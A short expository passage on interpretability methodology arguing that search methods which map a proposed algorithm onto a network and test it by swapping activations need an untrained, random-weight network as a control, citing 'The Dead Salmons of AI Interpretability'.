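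Flexible searches also need an untrained network as a control. Some methods match the steps of a proposed algorithm to parts of a network, then test the match by swapping activations between inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which such methods produced explanations for networks with random weights. If the same search succeeds on an untrained network, its success on the trained model does not show that the model carries out the algorithm.
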